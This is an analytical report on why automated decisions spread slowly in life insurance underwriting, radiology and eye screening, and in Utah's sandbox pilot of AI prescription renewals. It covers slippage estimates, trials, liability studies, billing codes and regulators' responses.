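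InsuranceNewsNet's *Munich Re Life US and Paperless Solutions Group Announce Risk Assessment Solution*, a press release for the companies' new underwriting product, gave a more optimistic industry average of 21% for the "straight-through" rate, citing Munich Re's own 2022 research. Insurers define that term differently, and the rate may also have fallen since then. *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Goehrke, 2023) reported a large increase in accelerated decisions between 2020 and 2022, but by 2024 Munich Re found little change from 2020.

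Munich Re suggests that the plateau occurred partly because insurers had opened the accelerated route to larger policies, which they examine more closely, and partly because new sources of health data revealed conditions that earlier programmes would have missed. Some insurers may also have deliberately limited how many people they approved by the accelerated route, because applicants were lying.

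The experts of 2013 were wrong, since traditional underwriting still handled 41% of applications in 2024. Thomson is harder to score because she didn't say how many insurers she meant by "many", but she was probably wrong, given an average of 12% four years after her deadline. George did best, since every programme in Munich Re's 2022 and 2024 surveys used prescription records. However, those surveys cover only insurers that had adopted accelerated underwriting, and he was forecasting what evidence underwriters would use, which is easier than forecasting when underwriters would stop being needed.

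Wallace's forecast is for 2027. If only 27% of applicants skipped the tests in 2022, that share would have to rise quickly for him to be right. McKinsey could be right about personal insurance as a whole but wrong about life insurance, because car and home insurers already give instant quotes.

The insurers in Munich Re's 2024 survey predicted that software would underwrite 49% of their life business by 2030 with no underwriter involved. Going from 11% to 49% in six years requires growth of 28% a year. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that is a speed of 0.34, much slower than the 1.5 that Fannie Mae's mortgage software reached. But the recent trend was flat. A 2026 survey by the insurer Pacific Life gives some sign of movement. Lisay's *AI adoption accelerates in life insurance underwriting* reports that about 20% of the more than 100 executives surveyed said AI was fully integrated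 into daily work, but this figure doesn't measure how many applications the software decides alone.

### Why mistakes take decades to show

A lender starts learning about its mistakes when borrowers miss payments. Freddie Mac was able to compare its scorecard with human underwriters after three years. A life insurer learns more slowly because it learns from deaths, and few healthy 35-year-olds die in any given year. If the insurer has fixed the premium for 20 years, it also cannot charge the customer more when it discovers that the premium was too low.

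Suppose an insurer accepts 10,000 people without tests and expects one in 1,000 to die each year, or ten people. If the true death rate is 12% higher, the insurer should expect 11.2 deaths. Nobody could notice that difference in one year, because the number of deaths varies by about its square root, here roughly three. For the excess to reach two standard deviations, the expected number of deaths D must satisfy

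0.12 × D ≥ 2 × √D

which gives about 278 deaths, or 28 years of waiting. Death rates rise with age, so the real wait would be somewhat shorter. An insurer with 100,000 such customers would need about three years, but only if it left the programme alone. In Gen Re's latest survey, 65% of insurers had made material changes to their underwriting programmes in the previous 12 months. By the time enough people have died to judge a set of rules, the insurer has probably replaced it.

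Thomson wrote in 2009 that there was little published evidence on how well the electronic tools selected risks, and she expected the studies to exist by 2020. But Seeman and Herzog report that in 2024 accelerated programmes still lacked credible data on deaths. Most had started in 2017 or 2018 with few customers, who were disproportionately young and healthy. Traditional underwriting had decades of consistent data, which the Society of Actuaries says allowed very precise pricing.

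### Mortality slippage

Mortality slippage is the extra mortality an insurer expects among people it accepts without full testing, compared with what it would expect if it had tested them. When there are too few deaths to measure slippage directly, insurers estimate it from holdouts and audits. They compare the risk class each person received with the class that fuller evidence supports, then calculate how many more deaths the correct classes imply.

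In a hypothetical example, the software puts 100 people in a class whose death rate is set at 1. An audit finds that 90 belong there, eight belong in a class with a rate of 1.5, and two, with a rate of 5, are so ill that the insurer should have refused them. The total is 90 + 12 + 10 = 112 instead of 100, so slippage is 12%. The two people who should have been refused account for eight of those 12 points. PartnerRe (2024) also found that rare but severe cases of this kind contributed most to slippage in real audits.

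The estimates vary widely:

| Method | Estimated slippage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Random holdouts, 16 programmes | 12% | Seeman and Herzog |
| Post-issue audits, 18 programmes | 15% | Seeman and Herzog |
| Random holdouts, 15 insurers | 17% (range −4% to 70%) | Klein and Li |
| Post-issue audits, 6 insurers | 9% (range 0% to 15%) | Klein and Li |
| Reinsurers' view of their best clients | 1% | Klein and Li |
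| Reinsurers' view of their worst clients | Over 20% | Klein and Li |

Seeman and Herzog have the best data, covering more than 33,000 checked cases from 2013 to 2023. The check supported the original risk class in 81% of them. Holdouts and audits catch different mistakes. A doctor's file can reveal an illness that a blood test misses, but it won't identify smokers whose doctors don't know they smoke, as a blood test does. Some applicants also withdraw when the insurer asks for a test, perhaps because they have something to hide, which makes holdout results look better than they should.

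Undisclosed smoking is a large part of the problem. Of the tobacco users these checks identified, 40% had not disclosed their tobacco use. Slippage rose over time in more programmes than it fell, possibly because applicants and sales agents had learned that a test was unlikely.

Whether slippage is worth accepting depends on the size of the policy. At Aite's prices, skipping the exam, lab work and doctor's statement saves $210. If the insurer expects to pay claims with a present value of $4,000 on a $500,000 policy, slippage of 12% would cost it $480, more than twice the saving. On a $100,000 policy with the same risk, slippage would cost $96, so skipping the tests would still save money. Insurers can raise prices to cover the loss, and a faster decision may stop customers from losing interest. But 21% of the insurers that answered Gen Re's question on pricing did not include slippage in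 their prices.

### How reinsurers limit the programmes

A reinsurer takes on part of an insurer's risk in return for part of the premiums, so it also pays for slippage. It sees results from many insurers, so it has a better view of the problem than any one of them. All 25 insurers in the *RGA Global Life and Health Underwriting Survey* (Lyons, Allen and Shaiban, 2017) asked reinsurers for advice when they brought in outside data. In Klein and Rudolph's survey, 57% of insurers named a reinsurer among those responsible for developing their accelerated programme.

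The reinsurers told Klein and Rudolph that it was easier to start conservatively and expand than to start aggressively and retreat. They said that random holdouts and the share of applicants an insurer aims to let through were among the programme features that most affected mortality. An insurer that promises its sales agents a high share will be tempted to accept doubtful cases. Limits on age and policy amount cap the possible loss, and in 2024 a third of the programmes in Munich Re's survey reserved their largest policies for younger applicants.

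This caution looks justified. Insurers in the 2019 survey typically assumed that mortality would be 1% to 10% higher without the tests, while Seeman and Herzog later put the usual range at 10% to 15%. PartnerRe also found that holdouts and audits often showed worse errors than the studies insurers had used to design their programmes. Munich Re and PartnerRe are reinsurers themselves and have reason to stress the danger, but insurers' own estimates have also risen. In Gen Re's surveys, the share of insurers putting slippage at only 1% to 5% fell from 21% to 12% in a year.

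### Whether the rules or slow feedback set the pace

US states regulate insurance, and their commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI (NAIC, 2023). Under the bulletin, insurers should test their systems and follow existing laws on unfair trade practices, according to BakerHostetler's *NAIC Adopts Model Bulletin on Artificial Intelligence*. The bulletin also sets out what information a regulator may request. It takes effect only where a state adopts it. Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* reports that 24 states had done so by April 2025, with little sign of enforcement.

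Colorado went further with a 2021 law, Senate Bill 21-169, which bars insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. A regulation that took effect in November 2023 requires life insurers to have a system for governing their use of such data. An insurer may still charge more for a higher risk of death. The harder cases involve factors such as credit scores, which may predict early death but also differ on average between racial groups.

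These rules came too late to explain the slow start. Insurers had chosen their age limits, amount limits and holdouts years earlier, and were already approving some policies without an underwriter. When Klein and Rudolph asked about the main challenges in building a programme, regulation was not among the top five answers, which were computer systems, the algorithm, the programme's design, smokers who lied, and persuading sales agents.

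The pandemic provides a better test, because lockdowns in 2020 made medical exams hard to arrange and insurers had to accept more people without them or lose sales. Between Klein's 2019 and 2022 surveys, the average maximum policy on the accelerated route rose from $800,000 to $2.1 million. Six of seven reinsurers attributed about half or more of the growth in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic. Insurers' own caution had evidently been holding them back more than the law, since they expanded once waiting meant losing sales, before the model bulletin existed, and kept the higher limits afterwards.

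Regulation may also have had less visible effects. Insurers must hold reserves against future claims, and most insurers in Klein and Rudolph's survey planned to add a safety margin because accelerated underwriting was new. The reserve rules therefore made uncertainty about deaths more expensive. Anti-discrimination rules may also have affected which data insurers use. Munich Re found that some insurers had moved from routine to occasional use of credit data between 2022 and 2024, though better medical data could equally explain the change.

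Slow feedback therefore delayed adoption more than insurance regulation did, but part of the delay came from a lack of capability. Software cannot detect a smoker whose records never mention smoking, and learning about deaths sooner would not change that. Electronic health records could fill some of the gaps, but only a quarter of the programmes in Munich Re's 2024 survey used them routinely before making a decision. Insurers complained that searches often found no record, or an incomplete one. Some of the insurers that expected the most automation by 2030 were counting on these records to improve.

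## AI that reads medical images

Life insurers largely set their own limits on what their software could decide. In medical imaging, regulators, health insurers and courts set limits too, and a licensed doctor normally signs the report on each scan. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a famous forecast about this field and gave a date for it.

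### Hinton's forecast and the demand for radiologists

At a conference in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious that within five years" deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists. A fuller quotation from Data Skeptic adds that "it might be ten years", and both periods have now passed.

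The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction about diagnosis from his advice about training, which was bad. The number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology job postings, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, in Radiology Business, reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

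Radiologists' average pay was $520,000 in one 2025 survey, 48% more than in 2015, and $571,000 in a later survey. US consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase to 2025 was closer to 10%. Hospitals ignored Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which would have worsened the shortage, and offered a record 1,208 residency positions in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

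The prediction about diagnosis is harder to score. Hinton said that software would do better than radiologists, a claim about capability, but he didn't say what share of scans it would read. Staff numbers aren't enough to score the prediction, because a hospital could use AI on every scan and still hire more doctors.

Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly in 2016 and meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, a June 2026 interview, he gave two reasons for his mistake. Demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper readings lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student, a radiologist who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans.

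He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he thinks he underestimated the time needed by about a factor of three. That would change his forecast from five years to 15, or about 2031.

His point about elastic demand is plausible but unproven. It can explain the growth in jobs only if AI has already made readings much cheaper. Americans have also grown older and more of them have health insurance, which would have increased demand for scans anyway. More scans also require more imaging technologists. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, O'Donnell and Jones (2026) estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than a labour market of its size should have.

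### What radiologists do and what the software may do

Diagnosis takes only about a third of a radiologist's time, according to an essay by Deena Mousa that Gans discusses. Radiologists also oversee examinations, check whether another doctor has ordered the right scan, explain results and teach. Some carry out procedures, such as guiding a needle or catheter through the body.

The share of the working day spent reading images limits how much labour better software can save. If reading takes a share *s* of the day and software cuts reading time by a fraction *c*, each radiologist can handle 1/(1 − *sc*) times as many cases. If *s* is one-third and software halves reading time, each can handle 1.2 times as many. Even if reading took no time, the figure would be only 1.5. In that case, a 50% rise in scans would keep every radiologist employed, provided the other work grew in line with the number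 of cases.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by July 2025. Each authorisation covers a stated use. A triage tool may move a scan with a suspected brain bleed to the top of the queue, and a detection tool may mark a possible lung nodule, but a radiologist still interprets the scan and signs the report. Most of the tools look for one finding in one type of image, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. According to Mousa, a manufacturer that retrains a model needs new approval.

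Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which alerts are false (Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026)).

Payment rules also keep a doctor involved. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. According to Mousa, liability insurers worry that a faulty program could repeat the same error on thousands of patients, while a careless doctor harms one at a time.

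### Models that lost accuracy at new hospitals

Part of the gap between Hinton's forecast and the outcome arose because early models were less capable than their test results suggested, rather than because adoption lagged. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested a network trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.82 on X-rays from a third system.

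The network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common at one of the two training hospitals, so identifying the hospital helped it predict the diagnosis there, but this was useless at the third hospital. A buyer at the third hospital would have been right to decline the software, and attributing the delay in adoption to distrust would be a mistake.

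### The Swedish mammography trial

The evidence for AI in breast screening is now much stronger. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, January 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

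Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is less certain that the extra detections prevented later cancers. In interim results, AI had cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial is good evidence that the software is capable when it assists radiologists. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test whether the software could clear a mammogram without one. The labour saving also depends on local practice. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to replace.

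Some screening programmes adopted AI without waiting for the trial. Denmark's Capital Region started using it in November 2021 to choose low-risk mammograms that needed only one reader. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues (2024), in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, compared about 60,000 women screened before the change with about 58,000 screened after it. Screening detected cancer in 0.82% of women after the change, up from 0.70% before, and the reading workload fell by a third. A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, since other things may have changed too. Britain has been more cautious, and in February 2025 its government announced a trial of its own with nearly 700,000 women.

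The Danish region had too few radiologists and a rule that required two readings, so it had a lot to gain from dropping one reading. It could do so without letting software decide alone.

### Whom jurors blame when a doctor and an AI disagree

A radiologist who uses AI leaves a record of every alert they overrule. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested how this might affect a lawsuit. About 1,300 people imagined being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some read that the radiologist had used no AI, some that the AI had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had found it. The table gives the share who sided with the patient.

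| Missed condition | No AI | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for overruling a correct alert, but agreeing with the AI when it was wrong gave the radiologist little or no protection from blame. In the brain-bleed case, participants were more forgiving if they learned that half of the AI's alerts were false.

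In an earlier experiment on treatment rather than images, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories. In each, an AI recommended either standard or unusual care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Doctors who accepted advice to give standard care were blamed less than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care, and so giving standard care, did not similarly reduce blame.

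These results suggest that a doctor who ignores AI and follows the standard of care may still face legal risk, at least in front of a jury. That complicates the view that this is the legally safest course. A radiologist could respond by following up every alert, but that would use up the time the software was supposed to save. A hospital could avoid the problem by not buying the software.

However, the participants read short case descriptions online, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. The findings may also not apply in countries where court-appointed experts determine liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) set out to study this question in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Neither of the two US experiments measured whether fear of a lawsuit had stopped anyone from using AI.

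### Eye screening without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. Early treatment prevents most of the harm, but fewer than two-thirds of Americans with diabetes have a yearly eye exam. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a doctor reviewing the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

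A worker at an ordinary clinic photographs the back of each eye. The software checks that the pictures are clear enough and looks for signs of more than mild disease. If it finds them, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If not, the patient is screened again in a year. The software makes only the referral decision on its own, and the specialist still makes the full diagnosis and chooses the treatment.

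In a trial of 900 patients, the software caught 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 200 have more than mild disease. At those rates, the software would refer about 174 of the 200 and miss 26, and it would refer about 74 people who didn't need it. A missed patient who returns a year later may be caught then, so a miss is less dangerous than it would be in a one-off test.

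The result was specific to that product. UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* reported that only one of the seven eye-screening algorithms researchers tested performed as well as human screeners. The authorised software has therefore had this capability since about 2018, but not every product on the market has it.

The manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an exceptional arrangement. This makes sense for the company because it knows the error rate better than any clinic and can spread the cost of a lawsuit over all its customers. Professional bodies also helped. The American Diabetes Association supported autonomous screening in its 2020 standards of care, and the organisation behind a widely used set of health-plan quality measures let such screening count towards its eye-exam target,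 according to *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*.

Patients seem to like AI eye screening. One man told KFF Health News that he used to take a bus to a specialist, have his eyes dilated and wait a week for the results, but that at a California clinic with the software "it takes minutes".

### Why a payment code was not enough

American clinics bill insurers using the AMA's codes. Autonomous eye screening did not get its own code, 92229, until January 2021, almost three years after the FDA's decision. Even then, the regional contractors that run Medicare set their own prices, and some paid nearly twice as much as others (American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*).

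By 2023, Medicare had a national price for having software read the images, and it was higher than the price for a doctor's reading. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) lists $40.28 for the software, $29.14 for a physician interpreting the images remotely, and $17.35 for staff review. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* gives a higher figure for the AI code, $45.75.

Clinics still rarely used AI to detect diabetic retinopathy from 2021 to 2023. *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Hutton, 2024) describes an analysis of billing codes in the health records of nearly five million Americans with diabetes. AI accounted for 3,440 of 154,136 cases of eye imaging, or 2.2%. Its use was flat, at 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. More than 80% of the patients who received it lived in the South, which suggests that a few health systems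 accounted for most of the use.

Insurance claims show the same pattern. In *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found 14,133 billed uses of AI services among 16 million commercially insured adults from 2018 to 2023. Of these, 10,575 were for a single product that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, so eye screening accounted for at most the other 3,558.

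These counts exclude AI that nobody bills for separately, which includes most of the tools radiologists use. By late 2024, only two machine-learning services, the eye screening and the heart-scan analysis, had permanent billing codes, according to *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence*. A hospital that buys a tool that has no code must recover the cost through faster or better work, which is difficult if the tool slows its radiologists down.

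Billing codes seem to affect which AI services get used. The heart-scan analysis received temporary codes in 2018, more than two years before the next group of AI services, and Manatt thinks this head start explains why it became the most used. Medicare claims for all AI services rose from 4,135 in 2018 to 157,956 in 2023, but part of that growth probably came from a Mayo Clinic trial of software that reads heart tracings. A rise in billing can therefore reflect one hospital's research project as much as a general change in practice.

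Cost is a likely obstacle to AI eye screening in small clinics. Suppose a camera costs $10,000 and the software company charges $25 per patient. If the clinic is paid $40.28 per screening, it keeps about $15 and needs roughly 650 patients to pay for the camera, before counting staff time or the work of connecting the software to its records. A clinic that screens 300 people a year would need more than two years to recover the price of the camera.

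Camera costs cannot be the whole explanation. Clinics also need a camera to send pictures to a human reader, yet the use of remote imaging read by people rose by 185% between 2021 and 2023, from a low base, while AI screening stayed flat. Clinics were evidently willing to photograph more eyes, but they mostly chose to have people read the pictures, even though Medicare paid more for the software and its maker accepted the liability. The software's fee, the work of installing it and unfamiliarity with it could each explain that choice, and the billing records don't distinguish between them.

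## AI prescription renewals in Utah

American clinics made little use of autonomous eye screening even after the FDA had authorised it. In January 2026, Utah announced that it would let Doctronic, a start-up with a medical chatbot, use AI for a much more common task, renewing prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce the rules that reserve this work for licensed professionals. Doctronic's AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, which suggests that those rules were not the main obstacle.

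### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state temporarily waives certain rules so a company can test a new technology. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's commerce department, negotiates the contracts. Its director, Zach Boyd, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the office considers products without a "good regulatory pathway" under current Utah law.

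Doctronic's October 2025 contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allows the company's AI to authorise prescription renewals. The state's licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. It makes a similar promise to any doctor who is named on a renewal but has no contact with the patient. Without that promise, few doctors would agree to be named on renewals authorised by an AI.

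Both promises depend on Doctronic keeping to the contract. It lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once by up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time for any reason. The first term ended in October 2026. The pilot was still running in late November, so the state has presumably extended the contract.

The contract covers about 190 medicines, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the medicine. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

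### One renewal from start to finish

Suppose a woman in rural Utah needs to renew her prescription for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on the list. She opens an account, proves her identity through an outside verification company, and photographs her pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks that the name matches hers. If it can't, it turns her away and gives her an email address for technical support.

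The software then looks her up in Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes her to a Utah-licensed clinician. Otherwise the chatbot asks what she takes the drug for, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes, and whether her health has changed.

If a patient's answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal and sends it to her pharmacy. If they raise a safety concern, or the case is too complex, a doctor decides. She can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

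The service costs $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors. But a patient with a regular doctor can often get a renewal just by asking the doctor's office.

### From full review to spot checks

The contract reduces human review in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, so this stage is assisted use. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy, when the patient may already have collected the pills. After that, doctors check a sample of 5% to 10% each month, and most renewals become unassisted decisions.

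Doctronic has moved through these stages slowly. In July 2026, doctors still reviewed every refill, though the company expected to fully automate them soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The contract applies the limit of 250 to the whole service, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes it as applying to each group of medicines, which would help explain the delay if that is correct. The published totals don't separate renewals a doctor approved in advance from any sent straight to a pharmacy, so the number of unassisted decisions by September could have been zero.

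### Who pays for a mistake

Utah waived its own power to punish Doctronic, but patients can still sue the company. Doctronic must also protect the state against claims arising from the pilot, and it carries malpractice insurance.

Doctronic's terms of service, however, included a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, objected to this clause. The terms also denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 for almost everyone.

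The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the other two restrictions for renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, an article published online in JAMA Internal Medicine in August still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. The maker of the autonomous eye-screening software, however, accepts liability in its contracts.

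A patient who sued might also find it hard to get evidence. Telehealth providers in Utah must normally keep a medical record and make it available to the patient, but the contract exempts Doctronic's AI from this duty. The company must still log the AI's decisions.

### What the company's doctors found

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. Otherwise, that doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate in 97% of recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare, which reported these percentages, describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases.

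Applied to 100 typical cases, those percentages give:

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 19 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was too cautious | 9 |

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, but 91% is the more natural figure. The company sought a second opinion only when the first doctor had doubts, so second opinions could raise the score but not lower it.

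Ordinary disagreement between reviewers, which is Fierce Healthcare's explanation for the disputes, can't fully explain them. If the first doctors had raised doubts at random, the second doctors should have sided with the AI in about 91% of the disputed cases, the same rate at which the first doctors agreed with it overall. They did so in only about two-thirds (six percentage points out of nine), so the first doctors were probably picking out renewals that really were more doubtful.

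All the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case using the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed an illness the patient never mentioned. The evidence from before the launch was also thin. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study, and choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an existing prescription is still suitable.

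The early safety record was reassuring but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. When its doctors and the AI disagreed, Doctronic rated the cases as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, but officials thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

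Later figures, published by the radio station KUER in October, look less impressive. They come from data that Doctronic had given the state and that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. From January to September, the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed about a quarter of them, or roughly 600. That seems consistent with a 72% approval rate only if most requests ended before the AI reached a decision. If the AI approved 72% of the cases it decided, it made about 830 decisions. In the other 1,500 or so requests, the patient might have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list.

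Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. If those 13 came from the completed renewals, they make up at least 2.2%, close to the 3% that neither of Doctronic's doctors accepted in the first five months. It is unclear whether a rate of 2% or 3% is worse than a busy clinic's, because nobody in Utah has put ordinary renewals through the same review. It is therefore too early to say when the AI became capable of the task.

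### The medical board's objections

In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. It argued that a renewal requires a fresh judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, often finds that a patient's health has changed after six months. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it’s appropriate now," he told the Associated Press, speaking for himself.

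The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) declined to suspend the pilot, pointing out that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. This was a fair answer to the immediate danger, but it didn't address the later stages. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, objected specifically to letting an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

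The main medical question is how much patient information the AI needs. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not whether a recent blood test revealed kidney damage. In May the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or offer a free video visit. It decided instead to recommend encouraging these steps and recording why patients declined. A strict requirement would have shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate.

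The office also argued that existing practice is often no better. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on dispensing history, telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and covering doctors work through queues of requests with little individual review. This is a good argument against holding AI to a higher standard than people. But the office conceded in the memorandum that a patient's record matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

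The memorandum also claims that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose safe use depends on blood tests. The memorandum itself proposes that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

In response to some of the board's concerns about specific drugs, officials proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and adding safeguards for several others. Patients on blood thinners such as apixaban would have to see a doctor at about 90 days and have a doctor review their treatment twice a year after that. These safeguards seem sensible, but each would bring back some of the human work the pilot was meant to save.

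### Federal law and the FDA

A state can promise not to enforce its own rules, but it can't waive federal law, which the contract leaves in force. The FDA regulates software that makes medical decisions, while states regulate the practice of medicine. Doctronic argues that its AI is practising medicine, which would put it under state regulation. Some experts think the product falls under the FDA's authority.

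Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This lets the pilot continue, but gives Doctronic much less security than a formal authorisation would, since the FDA could later decide to intervene.

### New pilots and a draft law

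Utah expanded the programme in October 2026 with three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's acne service goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can start a treatment rather than only continue one. It costs from $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). This is still assisted use, because for now a doctor must review every case (WBAP, 2026, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*). Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the new pilots could eventually run without human review.

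The state seems to have learned from the Doctronic dispute. It announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla's 12 months also start when its service opens to customers, whereas Doctronic's started at signing. Doctronic's service didn't go live until December 2025 (Deseret News, 2026), so it lost more than a month of its first term.

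On 24 November, the AI office published a draft law that would set longer-lasting rules, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An AI that acts before a clinician reviews its output could operate only under a temporary waiver agreement, and no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Checking only a sample of cases, or checking them afterwards, would not count as meaningful review. Doctronic would therefore need a waiver for everything beyond its first stage.

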